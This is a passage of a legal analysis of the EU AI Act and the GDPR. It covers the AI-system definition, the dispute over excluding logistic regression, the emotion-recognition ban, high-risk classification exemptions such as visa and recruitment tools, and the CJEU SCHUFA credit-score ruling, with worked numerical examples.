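- Classical heuristics: rules of thumb that programmers supply, as in a chess program that scores positions without having learned from data.
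- Simple prediction: forecasts that a basic statistical rule can match, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.
- Improving mathematical optimisation: learned shortcuts that speed up established calculations, such as weather simulations. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here.

The Commission's example of descriptive software is a sales dashboard that shows totals, regional averages and trends. It adds that the dashboard "does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote". Most software of this kind falls outside the Act for a reason other than the lack of a recommendation, although the example seems to put description at the unregulated bottom of a scale from measurement to recommendation.

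Suppose a shop sold 40, 50 and 60 umbrellas in the last three months. A dashboard that shows the average, 50, only describes data, so the Commission does not count it as an AI system. Using 50 as next month's forecast is simple prediction, which the Commission also excludes. A straight line through the three figures gives a forecast of 70, and this is probably excluded too because it is linear regression. If a neural network trained on weather and past sales forecasts 68, the dashboard contains an AI system, even though the shopkeeper would order about as many umbrellas as with a forecast of 70.

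A programmer could also add the rule "promote whatever sold best last month". The dashboard would then make recommendations without becoming an AI system, because a person wrote the rule.

The Act's definition of an AI system hardly matters for umbrellas, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It matters more in fields such as credit, where software can be high-risk only if it meets the definition.

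### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard way to turn facts about a person into a probability. A lender might fit this formula to records of its past borrowers:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 2 × (debts / yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

For an applicant who owes half a year's income and has missed one payment, z is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. If the lender refuses everyone above 20%, this applicant gets no loan. A neural network might return 24% and lead to the same refusal. If the exclusion covers credit scoring, the Act's high-risk duties could protect the applicant only if the lender used the neural network.

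The arithmetic does not clearly separate regression from neural networks. As the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it AI?* (2025), a single neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and normalises the result, much as a regression does. With the right normalising function, one neuron computes exactly the lender's formula. Logistic regression also fits the Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, in this case "repaid" or "defaulted".

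The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that the exclusion doesn't cover such scores. The passage concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation, which the Commission contrasts with systems that adjust "their decision making models". ICCL places a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits in the second group, which would make it an AI system. Under recital 12, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, yet the Commission treats a method's long use as a sign that it doesn't. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre".

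In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters finds the optimisation exclusion odd because many AI tools do nothing but solve optimisation problems. It suspects that the exclusion of weather models rests on a subjective view of their purpose.

ICCL has the better argument on the wording, but the Commission probably meant to exclude credit scoring. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over this technique had delayed the guidelines. The news service MLex then described the exclusion as a request from the financial sector, especially banks. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because lenders and life and health insurers commonly use regression. But the guidelines are not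 binding, so a court could still side with ICCL.

The German Banking Industry Committee gives the industry's reply in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper for German banks and insurers. The committee argues that people specify the structure of a regression, that anyone with the formula can trace each result, and that banks already validate these models independently and test them against actual outcomes. It says that applying the AI Act as well would duplicate existing supervision, but accepts that a regression can belong to an AI system if other components keep retraining it or generate its inputs.

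The lender's formula has the advantage of being easier to trace than a large neural network. An inspector can see at once that each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2. This is a good reason to demand less explanation from the maker of a regression, but it doesn't show that the method infers nothing. The committee associates AI with adaptive or untraceable mechanisms, but the Act does not require adaptation, and a frozen neural network can also return the same answer every time. Testing predictions against actual defaults also doesn't settle whether the lender should use a particular fact about people at all.

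The committee wrote in April 2026 because it saw signs that the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. A law would serve applicants better if it covered both kinds of score and required less documentation where the model is easy to inspect.

### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Besides predictions, the European Commission defines three other types of output. *Content* is new material such as text, images or music. The Commission notes that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, but recital 12 lists it separately because generative AI is so common. *Recommendations* are suggestions for specific actions, products or services. *Decisions* are conclusions or choices that a system makes in a fully automated process.

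The Commission says that predictions require the least human involvement of the four types of output, yet it defines decisions as involving no human intervention. The Commission may mean that people do little to produce a prediction, but anyone deciding how much oversight an output needs would want to know what people do with the prediction afterwards.

The boundary between recommendations and decisions is clearer. If a recruitment system names a candidate and a person evaluates the suggestion, the output is a recommendation. A recommendation becomes a decision if it is "automatically applied", as with Mara's pump.

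The Commission does not specify how thorough the human evaluation must be. If a recruiter approves 200 suggestions in ten minutes, spending three seconds on each, the outputs are still formally recommendations.

Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and any of the four satisfies the definition of an AI system equally well. This general definition therefore doesn't make oversight heavier for recommendations than for predictions.

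### Detecting a smile and inferring happiness

The Act's rules on emotion recognition do depend on the kind of output. Article 3(39) defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing.

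*Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, on ai-act-law.eu, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless the detection is used to identify or infer an emotion.

The table is based on examples from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025).

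| What the software does | Emotion recognition? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Counts how often newsreaders smile at the camera | No | Outside these rules |
| Infers from gestures or a frown that an employee is angry with customers | Yes | Banned |
| Infers from callers' voices that they are angry | Yes | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Infers that a pilot is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state | Outside these rules |
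| Infers emotion from the wording of an article | No, because text is not biometric data | Outside these rules |
| Tracks where students look during an online exam | No, unless it also detects anxiety or arousal | Outside these rules, but banned if it does |

The newsreaders and the angry employee roughly illustrate the distinction between measuring and inferring, but the pilot's case does not fit it. A camera records drooping eyelids, and software has to infer fatigue from them, just as it would have to infer sadness from a drooping mouth. The Commission also says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, although a diagnosis is an inference. The Act therefore singles out inferences about feelings and intentions and leaves out many others drawn from the same body.

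The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that the categories are hard to separate in practice. Pain and fatigue produce expressions that people can mistake for emotions, and neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish an emotion from a mood. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but its ban on inferring emotions at work and in education doesn't mention them. The Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too, while the Forum thinks the wording is narrower. The Forum gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that they intend to resign.

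Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, including during recruitment and admissions. The Commission says the ban covers these settings because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties on such systems.

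The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, but not to look for burnout or monitor stress in general. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may monitor the stress levels of someone who works with dangerous machines, but may not use the results to assess that person's performance.

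Even within one call centre, the legality of software that infers agents' anger depends on its purpose. Managers may not use it to track agents, but agents may use it solely for their own training if the human resources department never sees the results and the results don't affect the agents' jobs. The inference and its accuracy may be identical in both cases. These rules apply only to outputs that infer emotions, and their strictness depends on the setting and purpose.

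### The dispute over reading emotions from faces

Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Paul Ekman theorised that all humans share a few innate emotions, each with its own facial expression. Knowing Machines, a research project critical of the technology, lists Ekman's six emotions as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. If Ekman was right, software that detects a scowl comes close to measuring anger.

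Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of emotion. They say in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) that technology may detect the movements but not their psychological meaning. Barrett has said that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

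Together, these two facts mean that a camera that detects scowls perfectly can still be wrong about anger most of the time. Suppose employees are angry in 50 of 1,000 observed moments and scowl in 30% of those, which gives 15 angry scowls. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950 moments, that adds about 48. A camera that treated every scowl as anger would be right in 15 of about 63 cases, or 24%. Better scowl detection would not help, because all the errors come from inferring anger from a scowl.

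Later work supports the criticism. *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, from Northeastern University, describes a 2021 study of photographs of professional actors portraying emotions. The actors expressed the same emotion with a variety of faces, and similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. Fear, happiness and surprise were partial exceptions. Because the actors were performing, the photographs are indirect evidence of what people's faces do when they feel an emotion.

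Other researchers find more regularity in facial expressions. Cowen and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations across world regions. This is evidence against the view that expressions are arbitrary. But they linked expressions to situations rather than to what the people in the videos felt, and a tendency across millions of videos is weak evidence of what one employee feels at a particular moment.

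The most serious difficulty for regulators is that they have no reference for checking an inferred emotion. Software that detects smiles can be tested against the judgments of people who look at the same pictures, but no laboratory test exists for anger. The closest substitute is to ask the person, and employees have good reasons not to tell their employer that they are angry.

However, poor science cannot be the only reason for the ban. The Act permits shops to use the same software on customers, where it is just as unreliable. If emotion recognition became accurate, employees might have more reason to object to it, because their employer would then know what they felt.

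### A call centre that logs pitch

Ana, a hypothetical call-centre agent, usually speaks at an average pitch of 180 hertz. During one call, software logs 210 hertz. This is a measurement, which a technician could check against the recording. Her manager looks at the log, concludes that Ana lost her temper, and mentions it in her appraisal.

If the software had labelled the call "angry", the ban would clearly apply. But here the manager inferred the emotion. The law firm Bird & Bird raises the same problem in *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, using the example of software that detects a smile and a human who interprets it as happiness. The firm finds the Act unclear about who must infer the emotion.

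Article 5(1)(f) prohibits "the use of AI systems to infer emotions", and the manager arguably used the log to do that. Recital 18 also exempts expressions and voices unless they are used to infer emotions, without specifying who draws the inference. On the other hand, Article 3(39) covers systems *for the purpose of* inferring emotions, and the European Commission describes inferring as done "by the system itself".

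The *intended purpose* may help to settle whether a product infers emotions. If the maker promises in its brochure that managers will "spot frustrated agents", the product is for inferring emotions even if it displays only a frequency in hertz. If the call centre bought it to find faulty headsets, a manager's conclusion that an agent is frustrated looks more like a misuse of an ordinary measurement. Changing the label would not help the maker much, because the Commission warns against evading the ban by referring to "attitudes" and treats detecting "emotional arousal" as emotion recognition.

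The ban also applies only if the software is an AI system. Software that calculates pitch with a fixed formula, by finding how often the sound wave repeats, is not trained on data and is probably not an AI system, in which case the ban could not apply whatever the manager concluded. If the maker used a neural network to track pitch in noisy recordings, the ban might apply, even if Ana's log, the manager's conclusion and the appraisal were all the same.

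The manager's conclusion is also no better founded than a label from the software would have been. Ana may have raised her voice because the line was bad or the caller was hard of hearing. A manager who sees a log in hertz might be more likely to ask her why than one who sees the word "angry". But if the software falls outside the AI Act, nothing in the Act obliges the manager to ask.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would still protect Ana, since it applies to personal data whether or not AI is involved. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, described by the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. It did so without classifying the voice data as biometric, and it stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

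## Scores and preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions depends on what the software produces. The Act's high-risk duties depend first on the use the maker intends, and the kind of output matters only when the maker seeks an exemption. Software that sorts the documents in a visa application can be exempt, but not if it labels some of them "less useful".

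### The listed uses and the exemption

Medical devices become high-risk through device law. Most other high-risk systems qualify through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas falls under the annex only if its specific use is listed. In employment, for example, the list covers software that selects job applicants, but not software that tracks a company's general reputation as an employer.

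Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of human work that is already complete.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
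4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main attempt to make these conditions precise. The draft came out on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and is not binding.

Narrow procedural tasks include converting documents, sorting them into categories and finding duplicates. Improving finished work means refining it without materially changing the result, for instance by flagging a contradiction in a written decision. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking documents before the assessment begins.

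The condition on patterns allows the software the most influence. It might detect that a teacher has marked one essay far more harshly than similar ones, and the teacher may then change the grade. But the software must do this after the teacher has finished marking, report the discrepancy and leave any new grade to a person.

The Commission treats the four conditions as the only grounds for exemption, so a maker cannot argue that its score is harmless for another reason. It reads them narrowly because the exemption removes rules that protect fundamental rights. The exemption also does not cover systems that are high-risk through product law, so the maker of a class IIa medical device cannot use it, however modest the device's task.

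If a system is exempt, neither its maker nor the organisation that uses it has to meet any of the high-risk duties. For some organisations, those duties include assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is now consulting on a template for these assessments.

### A visa file, one function at a time

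Annex III covers software that helps officials examine visa applications. The table builds up such a tool from the Commission's examples.

| Function added | Can the tool still be exempt? |
|---|---|
| Scans the documents and converts them into searchable text | Yes |
| Files them in fixed folders, such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary" | Yes |
| Marks exact duplicates | Yes |
| Flags an incomplete form so that the applicant can complete it | Yes |
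| Hides the duplicates from the officer | No |
| Labels a letter "less useful" | No |
| Ranks the documents by how much they should count | No |
| Suggests a next step or assesses the applicant's credibility | No |

The tool loses the exemption if it hides any document, because the Commission rules out tools that filter out or hide documents and makes no exception for duplicates. There is a good reason for this. If the tool wrongly marks two payslips from different months as identical, the officer can compare them and notice the mistake, but if it hides one, the officer may conclude that the applicant never sent it.

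A tool with any one of the last four functions would lose the exemption. In the Commission's view, scoring, ranking or labelling documents by their usefulness involves a value judgement, which is likely to affect the assessment more broadly than filing them does.

This boundary separates describing a document from judging its worth, not measurement from inference. Even text recognition infers characters from patterns of ink, and filing a letter under "supporting evidence" requires some inference about what the letter is. An officer can check a description against the document, but to check a judgement of "less useful", the officer would need to know what the tool's maker thought should count in a visa decision.

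The exemption therefore depends on how much judgement the tool takes over, which differs from how much harm an error can do. If text recognition misreads a visa applicant's savings of €2,800 as €280, the visa may be refused, whereas a "less useful" label on a tourist brochure would probably hurt nobody.

### A recruitment tool

Suppose a company uses software to help hire a lawyer. The software first acknowledges each application and proposes interview times. The developer then adds a function that organises CV information into a searchable database. A later version checks each applicant's bar membership number against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The Commission considers all these functions exempt.

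The developer next adds a feature that compares each CV with the job description and labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit". The tool is now high-risk, even if recruiters can override every label.

Some of the Commission's other recruitment examples are harder to tell apart. A recruiter might type "five years' experience, employment law" into the exempt database and get 12 names. A sourcing tool that takes the same criteria, searches CV databases and job sites, and returns a shortlist of 12 names is high-risk. The examples don't make clear when a search result becomes a shortlist.

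Even a measurement can be high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is software that monitors the visual acuity and reaction speed of people applying to be pilots and evaluates whether they meet the thresholds for passenger flights. An optician could check the acuity reading, but the software is high-risk because the result determines who is eligible. A "not confirmed" result from a bar register check could also end an application, but the check only repeats a fact that the bar has already established, and staff follow up any problem. An applicant can also disprove a mistake about bar membership more easily than one about reaction speed.

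The Commission also treats software that writes job descriptions as exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but as high-risk if the software chooses the qualifications itself. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, objects to this distinction in its *Consultation Response* (2026), arguing that both versions are preparatory because neither evaluates an applicant.

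The Commission has the better argument. It notes that the stated qualifications strongly influence who succeeds, and that basing them on past recruitment can increase the risk of discrimination. For instance, requiring ten unbroken years of experience would exclude many parents before the company scored any CVs.

### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is high-risk whichever condition it meets. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Customs software that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

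The Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions. The software can be exempt for detecting patterns if it uses anonymised records of completed decisions. If it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption, so the rule then protects recruiters as well as applicants.

The "high fit" label does not qualify for the exemption, because it is not a narrow procedural task and it evaluates a person. The profiling rule is the closest Article 6 comes to a general rule about inference. Under it, the maker of a system for a listed use cannot avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system's inference about a person has little influence.

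AFME thinks this goes too far. It would count profiling only if the profiling materially influences an individual decision. Its example is a label for customers who prefer digital contact to the telephone. AFME is right that such a label does little harm, but the Act uses the word "always", and guidelines cannot change that. A bank that uses the label only to decide how to contact customers probably doesn't need the exemption anyway, because that use is not on the list of high-risk uses.

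### Linked systems and agents

A maker might try to keep the exemption by selling the harmless functions and the scoring function as separate products. To prevent this, the Commission treats linked AI systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The rule covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of linked actions. A component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed into the outputs that influence the case.

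Suppose text-recognition software reads applicants' incomes from their payslips and passes them to an AI system that scores credit risk. For simplicity, assume the system gives the same scores as the lender's formula from the discussion of logistic regression. It estimates a 17% probability of default for an applicant who earns €40,000, owes €12,000 and has missed one payment, which is below the lender's limit of 20%. If the software misreads the income as €10,000, the estimate rises to 55% and the lender refuses the loan. An inspector who tested only the scoring system would find that it worked correctly.

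AFME objects that the Commission's approach would cover text-recognition and translation tools. It wants regulators to ask whether each component contributes directly and materially to the decision. The example shows that text recognition can do so, so it would be a mistake to assume these tools are harmless. AFME's stronger objection is that a company that builds a workflow from three suppliers' products could become responsible for all of them without access to their training data or test results.

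AFME also describes an agent that prepares credit files. It retrieves documents, extracts facts, identifies missing items, consults the bank's policies and drafts a memo for a human reviewer. It does not score the applicant or recommend a decision, and a separate model assesses creditworthiness. AFME argues that the agent should not be classified as high-risk, and that logs of its actions and human approval should help show that it is separable from that model.

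The retrieval and the check for missing items resemble the exempt functions in the visa tool. It is more doubtful that the memo would be exempt. To write two pages from a file of 60, the agent has to decide which facts to include. Leaving out a letter that explains a missed payment has much the same effect as hiding it from the officer in the visa example. The logs would help an inspector find such omissions, but choosing the facts still wouldn't be a procedural task.

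In its *Statement* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raises the related concern that if the combined system profiles people, every AI system in it may become high-risk, including agents that only pass on information or coordinate work. DIHK also calls "material influence" vague. The Act's preamble clarifies this only slightly, by explaining the phrase as an effect on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome.

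### A human reviewer does not change the class

Under the trade association COCIR's proposal for medical devices, a radiologist's review would move the stroke program down two classes. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission argues that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of systems in the high-risk category, so a maker cannot use oversight to avoid that category.

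The role people play can still help show that a system's task is only procedural or preparatory, but a maker cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission gives the example of background checks that sort job applicants into low, medium and high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but the employer may set aside the "high risk" applicants before a caseworker looks at their files.

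DIHK disagrees and wants the guidelines to take a system's autonomy into account. It says decision-support tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), an advocacy group, thinks the draft already gives human oversight too much weight. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group argues that some examples wrongly suggest oversight can remove a system from the high-risk category, and it wants more emphasis on automation bias.

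DIHK's position would be reasonable if reviewers reliably caught errors, but a maker has to classify its system before selling it, when it cannot know how carefully each customer's staff will review the output. One customer may give reviewers ten minutes per applicant and another ten seconds. This is a good reason to leave human review out of the classification and require it as a duty, as the Commission does.

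### A narrow exemption in a scheme based on use

The Commission's employment examples classify two kinds of software differently because of how they are used, even though both might rank the same vacancy first. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker falls outside the high-risk list if the jobseeker runs it and nobody else sees the results. Software that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, because its output affects which jobs they get to see.

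Within a listed use, the kind of output matters mainly in whether it evaluates the case. Conversion, sorting and similar tasks don't. Scores, rankings, specific recommendations and automatic decisions do, and they all fall in the same class. The same duties therefore apply to a tool that gives an applicant 62 out of 100, one that recommends rejection and one that rejects the applicant automatically. The duties may be harder to meet for the automatic version, but the law has no heavier category for it.

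This supports only part of the argument for graded oversight. It makes sense to demand less of software that leaves the evaluation to people. But the Act doesn't distinguish further between an inference and a recommendation. The Commission's examples suggest this is because a score can determine whom recruiters consider as effectively as explicit advice when they face hundreds of applications.

AFME argues that even at this boundary, the exemption should depend on whether the software performs a substantive evaluation, not on the form of its output. Sorting files by existing scores would then remain exempt. For example, a university's software might list applications by exam marks that teachers have already given. The software would not evaluate the applicants itself, but the order could still affect which applications are read carefully.

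AFME's test is better in principle, because it would also cover an evaluation that the maker presents as a summary. But makers would have to judge for themselves what counts as substantive. An inspector can see from the screen whether a tool displays a ranking, but may need to study the whole decision process to find out whether the tool evaluates.

AFME also raises a smaller objection about preparatory tasks. The Commission says that an output meant to inform a person's assessment can count as preparatory only if it is a "general input or factor". One of its examples is a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. AFME wants the same treatment for tools that retrieve facts about the individual case without evaluating them. The Commission already exempts the CV database, which contains little besides facts about individual candidates, so it should accept AFME's point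 or explain why these tools differ.

AFME and CDT Europe both want material influence to be the main test, but for opposite purposes. AFME would exempt any system that lacks such influence. CDT Europe would deny the exemption to any system that has it, even one that appears to meet one of the four conditions. The Commission is closer to CDT Europe, because it interprets all four conditions in light of material influence but does not let a maker claim the exemption only because its system lacks that influence.

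The maker decides whether its own system qualifies, and no outside body has to approve that assessment. Before selling the system, the maker must write down its intended purpose, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the document, re-examine the classification and order the maker to comply. It can also penalize the maker if it finds that the maker misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties.

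Self-assessment is a serious weakness, because the maker saves money by concluding that its system is exempt. Registration shows outsiders which systems have been declared exempt, but a short description may not reveal that a "document organiser" ranks some files last. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argue that the Act's rules for the most capable AI models also rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

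DIHK worries that authorities will punish honest mistakes, and it wants sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. The Commission already links the penalties for misclassification to circumvention, which meets part of this demand. But if companies could rely on any assessment made in good faith, applicants would be unprotected whenever a maker was sincerely wrong.

Under the Act, the Commission may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that other listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. There is little experience to draw on so far because the duties have not yet started.

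### The final guidelines and the new dates

The Commission extended its consultation on the draft by a month, to 23 July 2026, and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The developments Uuk reported on 24 November include the template for impact assessments but no final guidelines, so the May draft appears to be the latest version.

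The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management for AI providers. The maker of the visa tool can already use the draft to judge whether a "less useful" label would make the tool high-risk, but most of the standards that would show how to comply are still unpublished.

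## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as a decision

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, but people whom a lender turns down because of a score already have some protection under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a company that only calculates probabilities can itself be making such a decision if lenders rely heavily enough on its numbers.

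### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its score is an estimated probability, for instance that someone will repay a loan. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. In other words, SCHUFA claimed to produce an inference and leave the decision to the lender.

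In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and it asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

### Article 22 and the gap in protection

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

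- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the organisation responsible must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

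If SCHUFA's defence had succeeded, OQ could not have used her right to an explanation against anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The lender might have owed her one, but lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at a score. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection. It also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the law treated scoring as a preparatory act and only the lender's refusal as a decision.

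The defence would also have given both companies a way to avoid the rule on solely automated decisions. If a bank employee signed every refusal after glancing at the score, the bank could argue that a person was involved, so its refusal was not *solely* automated, and SCHUFA could argue that it had not refused anyone. On the Court's reading, the signature doesn't help SCHUFA, because a computer produced the score without human involvement.

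The Court considered each condition of Article 22(1). The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", so the Court found the concept broad enough to include a calculated probability. The calculation was plainly automated, and it affected OQ significantly because of what banks do with low scores. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

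Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The mathematics of the score does not make it a decision. If the Wiesbaden court had found that banks often lend to people with low scores, the same calculation might have remained an inference.

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, which depends on whether section 31 of Germany's data protection act authorises the scoring. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it does, because section 31 regulates the use of a score and not its production. If section 31 does not authorise the scoring, SCHUFA has no legal basis for it and is in breach of Article 22.

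### One score, two lenders

Suppose an agency gives Jonas an 85% chance of repaying a loan. He applies to an online lender and to the savings bank where he has held an account for eight years. Both want at least a 90% chance.

The online lender automatically rejects everyone whose score is below 90%, so it rejects Jonas. The savings bank also looks at his account. Suppose that, among people with his score, a record as good as his is three times as common in those who repay as in those who default. His score means odds of 85 to 15. Multiplying by three gives 255 to 15, or 17 to 1, which is a 94% chance of repayment, so the savings bank lends him the money.

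The agency ran the same calculation and sent the same number both times. Under the ruling, it made an automated decision about Jonas when it supplied the online lender, and probably only an inference when it supplied the savings bank. The score didn't include a recommendation in either case. The ladder of output types doesn't allow for an output that goes from inference to decision without first being a recommendation.

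The Wiesbaden finding is also evidence against the premise that a bare probability leaves the judgement to whoever receives it, but it concerns the policy of banks. A bank that sets a cut-off has chosen in advance to follow the number, whereas an employee may defer to a number without having decided to.

Medical device law and the AI Act classify a product largely by the purpose its maker declares, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how customers use it. A credit agency could write into its contracts that lenders must not rely mainly on the score, but the clause wouldn't protect the agency if lenders ignored it. The test is therefore harder to evade by rewording the declared purpose, but also harder to apply before anyone has used the product.

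### The agency's responsibility for its customers

Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender. An agency that had changed nothing could therefore fall under the prohibition because a customer changed its lending policy. That looks unfair, since people are normally responsible for their own actions.

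The reply is that the agency plays a part in lending decisions. Lenders buy its scores to decide about loans, and the agency can ask lenders how they use the scores, audit them or stop supplying them. It is also the only party that can explain or correct a score. This is a good answer on explanations and errors.

It is less convincing for the other duties. An employee of the agency can review Jonas's score but can't grant him a loan, so "human intervention" by the agency gives him only part of what he wants. The exception for contracts doesn't fit well either, because Jonas wants a contract with the lender, not with the agency. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A court might accept the lender as that controller, but the agency would still have to show that its scoring was necessary for the loan.

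Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court, had proposed a narrower test. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that he would have asked whether the lender draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". An agency can learn about a consistent practice more easily than about a single loan officer's habits. The Court's answer omits those words, but refusal in almost all cases is a consistent practice, so national courts could reasonably interpret the ruling as still requiring one.

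An agency that can't tell which clients rely strongly on its scores would be safest treating every score as a decision. The savings bank's customers would then get the same explanations as the online lender's. This would cost the agency more, but the explanations would help people whose scores contain errors that the savings bank hasn't noticed.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

The ruling sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a credit score before the score counts as a decision. The CJEU writes that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, that the score plays a "determining role", and that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since a score might play a determining role for borderline applicants and hardly matter for anyone else.

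Refusal rates alone can also mislead. The table shows 100 hypothetical applicants with scores below 90% at each of three lenders. The additional lender is a car finance company with strict income rules. For simplicity, a low score never helps an applicant.

| Lender | Refuses after seeing the score | Would refuse without seeing it | Refusals that depend on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online lender | 100 | 40 | 60 |
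| Savings bank | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Car finance company | 95 | 90 | 5 |

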